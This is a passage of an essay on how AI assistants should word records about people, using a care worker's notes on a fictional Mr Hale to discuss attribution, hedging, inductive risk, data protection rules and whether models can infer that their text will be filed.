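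| Doubt | "Mr Hale claims he fell last week, but a neighbour says he had been drinking." | The worker doesn't quite believe him, or thinks the fall was his own fault. |

All three are better than "has an alcohol problem and falls frequently", because none of them includes an invented lasting condition. The uncertain version is the vaguest. It replaces Mr Hale's doubt about how many times he fell with the writer's doubt about whether he fell at all, and it leaves out the neighbour. With the attributed version, the reader knows whom to call.

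By writing "claims", the writer avoids vouching for something nobody saw, but also invites the reader to disbelieve Mr Hale. The word "but" makes the neighbour's account seem to contradict his, although a man can drink and also fall. Using "says" for the neighbour and "claims" for Mr Hale also shows whom the writer trusts more. A worker who checked this version against the conversation would still find both speakers' accounts included and nothing made up. Any help with Mr Hale's falls depends on someone believing that they happened. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that doubt reduced treatment more than blame or insult did.

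Sometimes a worker has good reason to disbelieve a subject. In one of Wesevich and colleagues' handoffs, a man reports severe pain from his bunions. In the biased version, the doctor says the pain disappears when the patient is looking away and tells the next shift, "Literally, don't do anything for that." In the neutral version, the doctor is still sceptical but presents the doubt as a personal judgment: "I don't expect bunions to be that painful, and it doesn't look like gout." The doctor then gives the treatment so far. The next doctor can disagree with that reasoning, which wouldn't be possible if the note had only used "he claims."

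### Can attribution sound like doubt?

Attributing a statement to the person who made it can also cast doubt on it. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students to write notes, contrasts a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The first wording presents the pain as a fact, while the second makes it sound subjective and perhaps suspicious. Huang and colleagues count "reportedly" and "appears to be" as signs of doubt. On this view, a model that adds "he said" to everything Mr Hale told the worker could make him look unreliable.

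The experiments don't settle how serious a problem it is to attribute statements to the patient, because their neutral notes often drop the attribution. In the neutral cirrhosis note, the patient "has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months", where the stigmatizing version has "claims to have remained abstinent". No doctor could have watched him for 18 months, so the neutral sentence is kinder but states more than the writer could know. "He said he has not drunk for 18 months" would avoid both problems. Comparing all three wordings would show whether readers hear suspicion in a plain "said".

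No one has run that comparison yet, but the risk seems greatest when a record attributes some statements and not others. If Mr Hale "said" he fell while the neighbour's remark appears as plain fact, a reader will trust the neighbour more. If both "said" something, the word casts much less doubt on either. Pain is different because everyone knows that only the patient can report it, so writing that a patient "states" he is in pain adds little except a hint that it might not be true.

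Quotation marks raise the same difficulty. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a 2024 review, gives the example of a note in which the patient states that the wound "busted open". The next nurse would learn just as much from "reopened", and the quotation draws attention to how the patient speaks. Mr Hale's "maybe twice" is worth quoting because a paraphrase could easily lose the "maybe".

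Record writers also express more doubt about some people than others. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (Walker, Love and colleagues, 2025) used software to find doubt markers in intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The markers were 3.8 times as frequent for patients with opioid use disorder as for other patients, and almost five times as frequent for patients without insurance as for those with private insurance. Social workers used them at 5.27 times the rate of physicians, but the data included only 47 social workers, and their notes probably contain more reported conversation, which gives them more occasions to use such words. The figure is still a concern for anyone building an assistant to write in the style of existing social work notes.

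Walker and colleagues found no clear difference in doubt markers between Black and White patients. But in a larger, more recent analysis of 13 million notes from 2016 to 2023, Johns Hopkins researchers found that clinicians were more likely to question the sincerity or competence of Black patients, according to Medical Economics.

In the Boston notes, doubt markers clustered by patient more than by writer. One reason may be that clinicians copy passages from earlier notes, which Walker and colleagues think makes an established description harder to change. An AI that summarises records could copy such passages faster. If the first note about Mr Hale contains "claims he fell", a summary written from the file might well repeat the verb, and its reader could not tell that the doubt came from a single word choice in that first note.

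### Why a blanket disclaimer doesn't help

If an operator ended every note with a sentence such as "AI helped to draft this record, which may contain errors" instead of choosing among these wordings, it would disclose the use of AI, which Bruff thinks decision-makers should be able to see. But it wouldn't help them judge Mr Hale's note, because the same sentence would appear on accurate and inaccurate notes. The manager would have no more reason to question the note's account of his drinking than his date of birth.

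In one version of their experiment, Yao and colleagues added something close to a disclaimer for models, a sentence in the system prompt warning that past decisions "may have been recorded wrongly" and that the written criteria determine the outcome. The warning reduced the influence of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek from 39.0 points to 21.8 but did not eliminate it. It also gave the model no way to tell a wrong decision from a right one.

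Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to make models' recommendations depend less on wording. On a smaller set of situations, the recommendation changed with the wording in 34.2% of comparisons. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and decide on those lowered this to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the question lowered it to 6.7%, about the rate at which the models' answers changed when the same question was repeated. In a care note, the equivalent of stating the probabilities is to write down who said what, instead of warning the reader to be careful.

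Putting "possibly" in every sentence has the same weakness as a disclaimer. If the assistant writes that Mr Hale possibly lives alone, possibly fell and possibly drinks, the reader can't tell which of these is in doubt and will soon start ignoring the word.

### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

A hedge is useful only if it reflects how confident the writer is. Most people would assume that a writer who says "probably" is surer than one who says "possibly", and a manager reading an AI-drafted note will assume the same. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use such words consistently, though they studied question answering rather than records about people.

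The researchers had 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions from 11 datasets, with instructions to hedge when uncertain. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the model's confidence in that sentence was 0.8. They averaged these scores over all the sentences in which the model used a given hedge, such as "possibly" or "likely", to get its typical confidence level for that hedge.

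This test is lenient, because a model could write "perhaps" when it was nearly certain and still do well, as long as it always used the word for that level of confidence.

The models used hedges fairly consistently within one type of task. A hedge's average confidence on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on similar questions with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different type of task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A developer who checked a model's hedges on medical exam questions would therefore learn little about how it hedges in care notes.

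The hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence, so one word meant much the same as another. Most of the consistency in how the models ranked them across tasks came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, because the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the researchers removed the no-hedge marker, the correlation dropped to 0.39, and for one of the Qwen models it dropped from 0.88 to 0.27.

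A reader can learn something from the fact that a model hedged, but little from its choice of "possibly" over "probably". Larger models were more consistent from task to task but distinguished even less between hedges. Assuring the model in a system prompt that it had good insight into its own uncertainty did not help, and the differences between its hedges shrank further.

The model's confidence is often the wrong thing to report in a record about a person. The "maybe" in Mr Hale's account is his own. A model could draft the note ten times, write that he fell twice every time and so count as fully confident by this measure, but the note would still be wrong. The model only has to keep his "maybe" and attribute it to him. Its own uncertainty matters when it can't make out the recording or has to guess who was speaking. If the recording is unclear, "the number of falls is inaudible" would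 tell the manager more than "possibly two falls".

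## What should change when a text becomes a record, and what should stay the same?

Most people would accept that a support worker can jot down "is it drink?" after visiting Mr Hale, and that the same question would look out of place in his file. They might disagree about how an AI assistant should handle the difference. It could write everything to a single standard, require more evidence for a claim when an error would do more harm, or follow the rules of the profession whose record it is writing.

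Much of the argument for these views predates AI assistants. It comes from philosophers who asked how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis, and from data protection law, which already applied to care files written entirely by people.

### One standard for everything

The main argument for a single standard is that a private draft can end up in a file, and nobody is likely to go back and check it more strictly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows how people will use its text. A model that can't tell which drafts people will file can avoid the problem by writing every draft as if it will become a record.

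A lower standard for drafts could also excuse carelessness. A worker who rereads a false sentence in her notebook before her next visit may start to remember the first visit as the sentence describes it.

Data protection law also makes no general exception for drafts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius write in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2020) that this duty covers almost all commercial and bureaucratic use of personal data. UK law has the same principle, so a council can be responsible for a false statement about Mr Hale even while the statement is only in a drafts folder.

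However, in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a candidate's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that whether data is accurate depends on why someone collected it. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that wrong answers in an exam can be accurate data, because they correctly show how the candidate performed. By the same reasoning, "is it drink?" can be an accurate record of what a worker wondered, even if it is a poor description of Mr Hale.

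A single standard works well for truth, since no kind of text benefits from a false sentence, but less well for the other things a file needs. A stranger reading about Mr Hale in the spring needs dates, sources and a note of what the worker didn't ask, while the worker herself may want only five words to jog her memory. If the assistant gave her a full case note every time, she would probably stop using it to think things through.

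### When a mistake costs more

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for a variable standard of evidence in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake" (quoted in Jeffrey, 1956, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*).

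Jeffrey illustrates the argument with two factory tests. One makes it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus, and the other makes it equally probable that a batch of roller-skate bearings is sound. A manufacturer could reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied this to studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A false positive makes dioxins look more dangerous than they are, which leads to needless regulation, while a false negative leaves the public exposed. For any test, a stricter standard of evidence reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so whoever sets the standard has to decide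 how bad each mistake would be.

An assistant writing about Mr Hale faces a similar choice. It could record a problem he doesn't have, or leave out one he does. The evidence it needs before recording a problem depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as a short calculation shows.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of recording it when it is false, and C2 the cost of omitting it when it is true. Assume for now that the assistant can only state the claim as fact or leave it out, and that getting it right costs nothing. Stating the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Omitting it has an expected cost of p × C2. Stating it is at least as good as omitting it when:

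(1 − p) × C1 ≤ p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 ≤ p × (C1 + C2), and therefore:

p ≥ C1 / (C1 + C2)

It is enough to judge how many times worse one mistake would be than the other, so nobody has to put a value on Mr Hale's reputation.

| Which mistake is worse? | C1 | C2 | Lowest probability for stating the claim as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A false label, nine times worse | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
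| A missed danger, four times worse | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

Suppose the neighbour's remark makes it 30% likely that Mr Hale has a lasting alcohol problem. If the reader is a manager who might wrongly blame his falls on drink, a false label could well be nine times worse than an omission. The threshold for including the label is then 90%, so it stays out. Missing a real risk of falling might be four times worse than recording a fall that didn't happen, which puts the threshold for recording the fall at 20%. His own account makes a fall much more likely than that, so it goes in.

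This can go wrong when the reader changes. A doctor who is about to prescribe Mr Hale a sedative might consider a missed drinking problem four times worse than a false record of one, because alcohol and sedatives are dangerous together. That lowers the threshold to 0.2, so the same 30% probability would now lead the assistant to write "has an alcohol problem" as fact, although the statement is probably false.

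That can't be right, because a 30% chance is a good reason for the doctor to ask about alcohol before prescribing, but not a reason to believe that Mr Hale has a problem. The formula is a reasonable guide to when to act on a claim, but using it to decide what to assert could fill files with false warnings that look like established facts to the next reader.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue against letting social consequences set the standard of evidence. They say it invites wishful thinking and, because people disagree about social values, makes scientific disagreements harder to resolve. They would judge whether evidence supports a claim separately from deciding what to do about it. Their subject is science, but their worry is reasonable for care records too. A council short of money might sincerely consider missing someone's needs less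 serious than the person's family would. The same evidence would then be enough to record a claim as fact in one council's files but not in another's.

### Leaving the decision to the reader

Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner that a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. The statement that a vaccine is free from active virus doesn't specify who will receive it. The evidence might be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. If a scientist makes a single decision for both, it will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone else. That is also a reason not to write every private draft as if it were going into the most sensitive file.

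Jeffrey proposes that the scientist report how probable the statement is and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves. Mr Hale's manager and his doctor are in a similar position, because they have different uses for the same remark about drinking.

A care note can't follow this advice literally. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that Mr Hale has an alcohol problem, and the 30% above is invented. A model that put such a figure in his file would make a guess look precise. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal would be hard to put into practice, and that physics textbooks list laws without a degree of confirmation beside each one.

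The note can still give readers the evidence. "A neighbour said he had been drinking" is a much safer claim than "he has an alcohol problem", because the worker heard the neighbour say it. It easily meets even the 0.9 threshold. The doctor can ask about alcohol before prescribing, and the manager can see that the remark is second-hand. For many claims, with attribution, the writer doesn't have to choose between asserting something doubtful and leaving it out.

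Attributing the remark to the neighbour can also do harm, because it may still prejudice a reader if the neighbour was wrong, and a reader may not take it seriously enough if the neighbour was right. Suppose a false label does 9 units of harm, omitting a real problem does 4, and an attributed remark does 1 whether or not the problem is real. Omission then does the least expected harm when the probability of a real problem is below 25%, stating the problem as fact does the least above about 89%, and attribution does the least in between. At 30%, the expected harm is 6.3 for stating it as fact, 1.2 for leaving it out and 1 for attributing it.

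The result depends on how much harm an attributed remark does. If that harm were 3 instead of 1, attribution would never be the least harmful choice. Nobody knows the real figure for care notes, but the example shows that a writer needs a reason to put gossip in the file even when the note names its source.

Rudner had anticipated the idea of reporting probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. The objection matters less for Mr Hale's note than for science. The worker does have to accept that she heard the neighbour correctly, but that is far easier to judge than whether Mr Hale has a drinking problem.

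Douglas raises the more practical difficulty that writers make judgements long before they reach a conclusion. A 1978 rat study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists examined the study's liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last review, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not readily agree and settled cases by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its rules. A pathologist who called every borderline slide benign would produce few false alarms but miss some cancers, and regulators who saw only the totals would not know which slides had been borderline.

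An AI assistant makes choices like these whenever it summarizes. If Mr Hale had said he "went down on one knee by the sink", the assistant would have to decide whether that was a fall, and a manager who saw only the number of falls couldn't question the decision. Where a category is doubtful, the assistant should keep Mr Hale's words. It can't do this for an entire hour of conversation, so it still has to judge what matters to a later reader. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele similarly argues that people who advise governments cannot, for practical reasons, avoid such judgements.

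Douglas also says that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but are never evidence themselves. Missing a drinking problem in someone taking sedatives would be terrible, but that doesn't make it more likely that Mr Hale drinks.

The only way to reduce both kinds of mistake is to get better evidence. In Douglas's field, a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million, but Mr Hale's worker can telephone him. An assistant could notice that the only evidence of drinking is a neighbour's remark and suggest that she ask Mr Hale, which would probably do more good than any choice of wording.

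### What professional and legal rules require

Isaac Levi also made a philosophical case for following a profession's rules, in a 1960 reply to Rudner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Levi observed that scientists commit themselves to certain standards of inference when they join the profession, such as rejecting a hypothesis when the result is significant at the 5% level. The profession may have weighed the consequences of error when it set that standard, but the individual scientist doesn't weigh them again for each result.

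This has advantages for records. A tired worker doesn't have to decide how bad a false label would be, and neither does a model, whose estimate might change between runs. Readers know what to expect from a note, and Mr Hale can hold the council to a rule that it didn't make up for his case.

UK data protection rules apply to more than one profession. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that personal data is inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". An opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it concerns disagrees with it or because it later proves wrong, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. When information comes from someone else, the organization must record it accurately along with its source. The ICO also expects organizations to make more effort to check data that will inform decisions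 with a significant effect on someone. Its *A guide to the data protection principles* is under review following a new data law, and some of the details may change.

Doctors often have to record a possible diagnosis before anyone can be certain. According to the ICO, if tests later rule it out, the original entry is still accurate as a record of what the doctor thought at the time, and it may help whoever treats the patient next. Lack of proof is therefore not a good reason for a model to omit a working diagnosis, as one scribe in Fox and colleagues' audit might appear to have done with gastroenteritis. A care file can record a worker's professional judgement in the same way, along with its date and what it was based on.

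Police records are subject to a more explicit duty. *Law enforcement processing* (2018), Part 3 of the UK's Data Protection Act, requires police and other authorities to distinguish data based on facts from data based on personal assessments "so far as possible". The EU's Directive 2016/680 contains the same duty. Part 3 also requires a clear distinction, where relevant, between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and witnesses. An AI summary that describes a witness as a suspect would break that rule even if it reported every event correctly.

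Part 3 requires an authority that passes data on to include the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete and reliable the data is. This is close to Jeffrey's advice, except that the authority passes on evidence instead of a probability. For example, "He shouted and stepped towards the officer" lets a prosecutor assess the man's behaviour, whereas "He was aggressive" is already an assessment. These duties apply whether a person or an AI drafts the report, and are separate from newer laws on AI police reports.

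Whether a record states a claim as fact or as opinion affects how easily its subject can have it corrected. Mr Hale has a right to correction if his file wrongly states as fact that he has an alcohol problem, but his position is weaker if it says that his worker believes he has one. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains that an organization doesn't have to change a disputed opinion, though it can add the person's own statement to the record. Greater Manchester Police warns that it may be difficult to show that an opinion is inaccurate. Marking a claim as an opinion is more honest, but it can make the claim harder to remove.

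Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that the law should protect people better than this, and that, properly understood, it already does. They define an opinion as a claim that someone reaches by interpreting known facts to produce new, probable ones, and they argue that the accuracy principle applies to these new claims too. Their view is contested, but their definition suggests that it is useful to record the facts beside the opinion. If the file shows that the worker's belief rests on one remark from a neighbour, Mr Hale has something specific to dispute.

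AI drafting adds a problem that these rules don't address directly. A record should make clear whose opinion it contains, but if the model inferred the alcohol problem and the worker approved the note without thinking about it, no person had formed that opinion before the model wrote it. So a model drafting a record should not add its own characterizations. If the worker gives an opinion, the model can record it as hers.

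The rules don't cover every choice, such as whether to put "maybe twice" in quotation marks or how many of a neighbour's remarks to include. A profession's habits can also be worse than its rules, as the doubt markers in social work notes show. A model should therefore follow the published rules and use old notes, at most, as a guide to layout.

### OpenAI's distinction between style and truth

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is relevant to which parts of a model's writing should depend on context. It ranks instructions by authority. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that apply unless someone asks for something else. The defaults come in two kinds.

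Context alone can change weaker defaults, such as tone and style, which OpenAI calls guidelines. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it can swear without being told to, though it usually avoids swearing. Only an explicit instruction can change stronger defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", because an explicit instruction makes the change visible.

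Under this policy, if a request looks like a care note, the model can infer that it should use full sentences, a neutral tone and the third person, but not that the council would prefer a firmer account of Mr Hale's drinking. It also can't be less careful about the truth because a request looks like rough notes.

The line between style and truth is less clear in practice. Cutting "maybe" from Mr Hale's "maybe twice" looks like a matter of style, but it also changes what he said. Claude Haiku made a similar change when it deleted a student's "perhaps" while correcting grammar. A workable test is to treat any edit, however small, as affecting truth if it would lead a reader to believe something different.

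The policy also protects the user better than it protects the subject. A developer or user can explicitly override the truthfulness default, within OpenAI's fixed rules, but Mr Hale is neither, so he cannot. OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models to follow the principles it sets for those products. The operator of a care-recording tool could therefore write a system prompt that favours the council's version of events, although data protection law would still apply to the resulting file.

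This is only one developer's policy, and it describes aims that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet. Still, its basic idea suits records well. A model can adapt to a guess about where its text is going, but only if a wrong guess would affect the text's form and not its accuracy.

### Which features should vary

No single view is enough. Every text should meet the same standard for truth and for how certain it makes a claim sound. The harm an error could cause should influence what the assistant includes and what it suggests checking. Professional rules should determine how a record presents opinions, sources and corrections. Five features could reasonably differ between the worker's private notes and Mr Hale's file.

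| Feature | Private notes | File |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Anything the worker may want to remember | What a later reader needs in order to understand or decide |
| Attribution | Brief, such as "neighbour: drinking" | Who said it, when, and whether they saw it themselves |
| Labels | Shorthand that the worker understands, such as "drink?" | What people saw or said, or a named person's judgement with its basis |
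| Gaps | Often unnecessary, because the worker knows what she didn't ask | Marked, as in "The worker did not ask how he fell" |
| Speculation | Welcome if it is clearly a guess | Only as a named person's assessment, or as a question to follow up |

"Mr Hale has an alcohol problem and falls frequently" would be an inaccurate note whether it was private or part of an official record. So would a note that changed "maybe twice" to "twice". The private version can be as rough as "fell last wk, maybe x2, nbr says drinking, link??" and still be accurate. It keeps Mr Hale's uncertainty about how often he fell, attributes the remark about drinking to the neighbour, and uses question marks to show that the link between the two is only the worker's guess.

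A file needs fuller attribution because its readers have less context. The worker remembers that the neighbour was standing in the hall and seemed annoyed. A manager who reads "neighbour: drinking" can't tell whether the neighbour saw Mr Hale drink, saw bottles in his bin or was repeating someone else's story. The note should say which it was, or say that the worker didn't find out.

The wording in both columns should be equally kind. A label such as "difficult" is vague even in private notes, and "refused to let me look at the stairs" would help the worker more. But she is the only reader of those notes, and an assistant that corrected her vocabulary while she was thinking would be a nuisance, so it can reasonably leave her wording alone.

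### Would careful records hide real dangers?

If an assistant knows that a court or a complaints officer may read a file, it might leave out anything that nobody can prove. Every sentence would then be defensible, but the file could be useless because it would omit possible problems that its readers need to know about.

Institutions have a reason to prefer this kind of caution, because Mr Hale can complain about a false sentence but not about an omitted warning he never knew existed. If the people who configure an assistant learn mostly from complaints, they will tend to overestimate C1 and underestimate C2. Much of the harm they have in mind may also be harm to the council, when the formula should count harm to Mr Hale.

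Suppose the neighbour had instead said that Mr Hale's son shouts at him and keeps his bank card. The worker has no proof, and the neighbour may have a grudge. Leaving the remark out could expose Mr Hale to serious harm, but writing "financial abuse by son" could seriously harm the son, who is now also a subject of the record and was not there to answer. The note should attribute the remark to the neighbour, give its date, and state whether the worker has asked Mr Hale about it and who will follow it up.

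The threshold of 0.2 makes sense for this purpose. A fairly small chance of serious danger is enough to justify mentioning it and asking someone to check, but stating it as fact in the record requires much more evidence. An operator that tells a model to be careful because its text is going into a file should make both points. If the prompt only warns against unsupported claims, the model could easily write a note that looks fine but omits the bank card.

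A weakness of this answer is that several attributed rumours in one file can look like a pattern, even if they all began with the same neighbour. The assistant can reduce this risk by including second-hand remarks only when they bear on a decision or a possible danger, and by noting when two entries have the same source. Some risk will remain, which is probably worth taking for the bank card but isn't for a neighbour's remark that Mr Hale is "a bit odd".

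### Is there still room to think out loud?

People who do difficult work need a place to try out ideas that may be wrong. The worker may want to weigh the idea that Mr Hale is drinking alongside other explanations, such as a new medicine, poor eyesight or a loose carpet. An assistant can help by suggesting possibilities she hadn't considered. If it answered every such request in the guarded language of a case file, she would lose that help and might not question her first explanation.

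This is a strong argument against making everything sound like a record, and it doesn't require the model to be any less truthful. "Drink could explain the falls, but so could his tablets" is frank and speculative but still accurate. The model can explore possibilities as far as the worker likes, provided it doesn't present one of them as something that happened.

However, data protection law may still apply to a private draft on a council's computer, and the worker or a colleague may later paste it into the file. Each speculative sentence should therefore show that it is speculation, as "Ask whether he has been drinking" does by framing the idea as a question. A heading such as "Possible causes to ask about" isn't enough, because it can be lost when someone copies a line from the middle of the list.

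When the worker has finished thinking and asks for a note for the file, the assistant should write it from what Mr Hale and the neighbour said. If it polished the rough notes instead, her guess about drink could end up in the file without its question mark.

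## Can a model infer where its text is going?

A worker who asks for "a note for his file" has told the assistant where the text is going. Many people will type only "write this up", and the assistant has to guess from the rest of the conversation. It's often easy to guess correctly for a single request, but much harder across all the requests a general chatbot receives.

### What a model has to go on

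Suppose Mr Hale's worker pastes in a form with the headings "Reason for visit", "Risks identified" and "Actions agreed", followed by the two remarks. Almost any current model would recognize this as a care note. Headings are one of several cues that suggest a text will become a record, and all of them can mislead.

| Cue | Why it suggests a record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Form headings | Institutions use fixed headings so that readers can find things in a file | Students and trainers fill in the same forms for invented cases |
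| A case number | A file on the person already exists | An email to rearrange a visit may quote the number too |
| Professional vocabulary, such as "safeguarding concern" | The writer probably has a job that involves keeping files on people | Professionals use the same words when they are only thinking aloud |
| The tool the model writes to | A function called "save_case_note" would put the text straight into the system | Copying and pasting from a chat window involves no tool |
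| The operator's description of the product | An assistant for social workers will often produce care notes | Staff may use it for team meetings and supervision as well |

The tool is the best of these cues because it is about where the text goes, while the others are mostly about the writer or the job. In the message format in OpenAI's Model Spec, the operator's instructions list the tools available to the model, with some documentation for each, and the model can address a message to one of them. How much this helps depends on the developer. The name "save_case_note" leaves little doubt about where the text is going, but the developer could call the same function "submit".

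The model has no access to what happens after it replies. OpenAI was arguing for written rules when it wrote that an assistant "rarely knows" how people will use its text. It argued that even if a model could work out the right behaviour with enough research and thought, a rule would make that behaviour more predictable.

The Model Spec says that in applications companies build on OpenAI's models, the assistant has "no way of knowing" whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user does or sees. One company might show the worker the draft in an editing window, while another files it unread. Unless the companies tell the model how they handle the draft, it receives the same input from both.

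The model can also lose cues in a long conversation. ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process, and gives priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts. If the worker mentioned Mr Hale's file on Monday and asks for a shorter version on Thursday, the mention may no longer reach the model.

Sometimes a model can't infer where its text is going because the user hasn't decided yet. A worker who asks for a summary in the morning may decide only that afternoon to put it in the file. A more capable model would be better at interpreting cues, but it still couldn't detect a decision she hasn't made.

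### Do models represent the stakes?

A model may respond to context that it never mentions. Researchers have looked for signs of this inside models, but the context they studied was whether a conversation is high-stakes, not whether someone will file the text.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, recorded the activations in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, while it processed 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. The high-stakes ones came from a set of questions about decisions such as leaving a partner or quitting a job. The researchers averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

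v = mean(high-stakes activations) − mean(low-stakes activations)

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations. While the model answered a new prompt, the researchers replaced its activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Adding v on low-stakes prompts made the answers more hesitant, with more words such as "carefully", and subtracting it on high-stakes prompts made the answers more directive. Larger values of α had larger effects.

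The examples are less impressive than the description. When asked whether a 20-minute walk or some stretching would be better, the altered model recommended weighing the cost of a new laptop against long-term financial goals. This response is cautious but doesn't answer the question, and it suggests that v captured some of the subject matter of the high-stakes prompts, such as money, along with their seriousness. Cahyono and Subramanian give examples of the effect but don't count how often it occurs, so the experiment is only weak evidence that this model has a general sense of the stakes.

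Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, provide better evidence. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcriptions and conversations about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, which means that a probe would rate a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one about nine times in ten. Because a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, it needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model that does the job equally well.

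The results are worse when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users. They recommend using a probe as a first filter, because it takes little compute, and sending uncertain cases to a larger model. A few dozen labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used also noticeably improve its performance.

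The test was easier than real use in some ways. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers discarded the texts that it found ambiguous. Single words could also cause the probe to make errors. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed "emergency".

Whether a text is high-stakes is also a separate question from whether it will become an official record. Of the medical transcriptions that the researchers used, GPT-4o had labelled half low-stakes, so a good detector of stakes would miss many texts of a kind that hospitals routinely file. It might well miss Mr Hale's case too. An old man's vague remark about a fall and a neighbour's gossip sound like small talk, and become serious mainly because of who reads them later. The detector would also flag a conversation in which someone asks a chatbot about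 chest pain, although nobody will put that conversation in a file.

A developer could instead train a probe to detect where a text will end up. The training examples would need labels showing what happened to each text, which the company behind a general chatbot rarely learns. The operator of a care-recording tool could collect these labels easily because its own software saves the notes, but for the same reason it has the least need for a detector.

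### Why most flagged chats might not be records

Even a detector that is right most of the time can be wrong about most of the chats it flags. This happens when few chats end in a record. In an invented example, 2% of the conversations on a general chatbot do so. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 chats, the results are:

| | Ends in a record | Does not | Total |
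|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged chats, or about 27%, are records. The same calculation in probabilities is:

P(record | flagged) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The false alarms outnumber the records because they come from a group 49 times as large. If half of all chats ended in a record, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on sets with equal numbers of high- and low-stakes texts, so their results don't show what share of flags would be correct on an ordinary chatbot. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of the flags to be correct when only 2% of chats end in a record.

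Suppose a record detector matched their best probe at its strict setting, catching 43% of records and wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. It would find 86 of the 200 records and raise 98 false alarms. Nearly half its flags would be correct, but it would miss more than half of the records.

The two kinds of mistake harm different people. If the model wrongly treats a text as a future record, the requester gets a stiff, fully attributed note when she wanted help thinking, and she will probably notice and complain. If the model fails to recognize a future record, a careless description may go into someone's file, and that person may never find out. Complaints will therefore mislead the developer again, this time into letting the model miss too many records.

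If 27% of the flagged chats are records, there are about 2.7 false alarms for every record found. Treating all the flagged chats as records is worthwhile if missing a record does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely if the assistant only adds the neighbour as the source of a remark, since a false alarm then gives the worker just half a line of extra text. It's less likely if the assistant refuses to speculate about why Mr Hale fell.

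The results are quite different for a tool that social workers use mainly for case notes. If 80% of its texts become records, nearly 99% of the same detector's flags are correct, but about 30% of the texts it doesn't flag are also records. The operator would therefore do better to ignore the detector and treat every text as a record unless the worker says otherwise.

### Cues that also describe the writer

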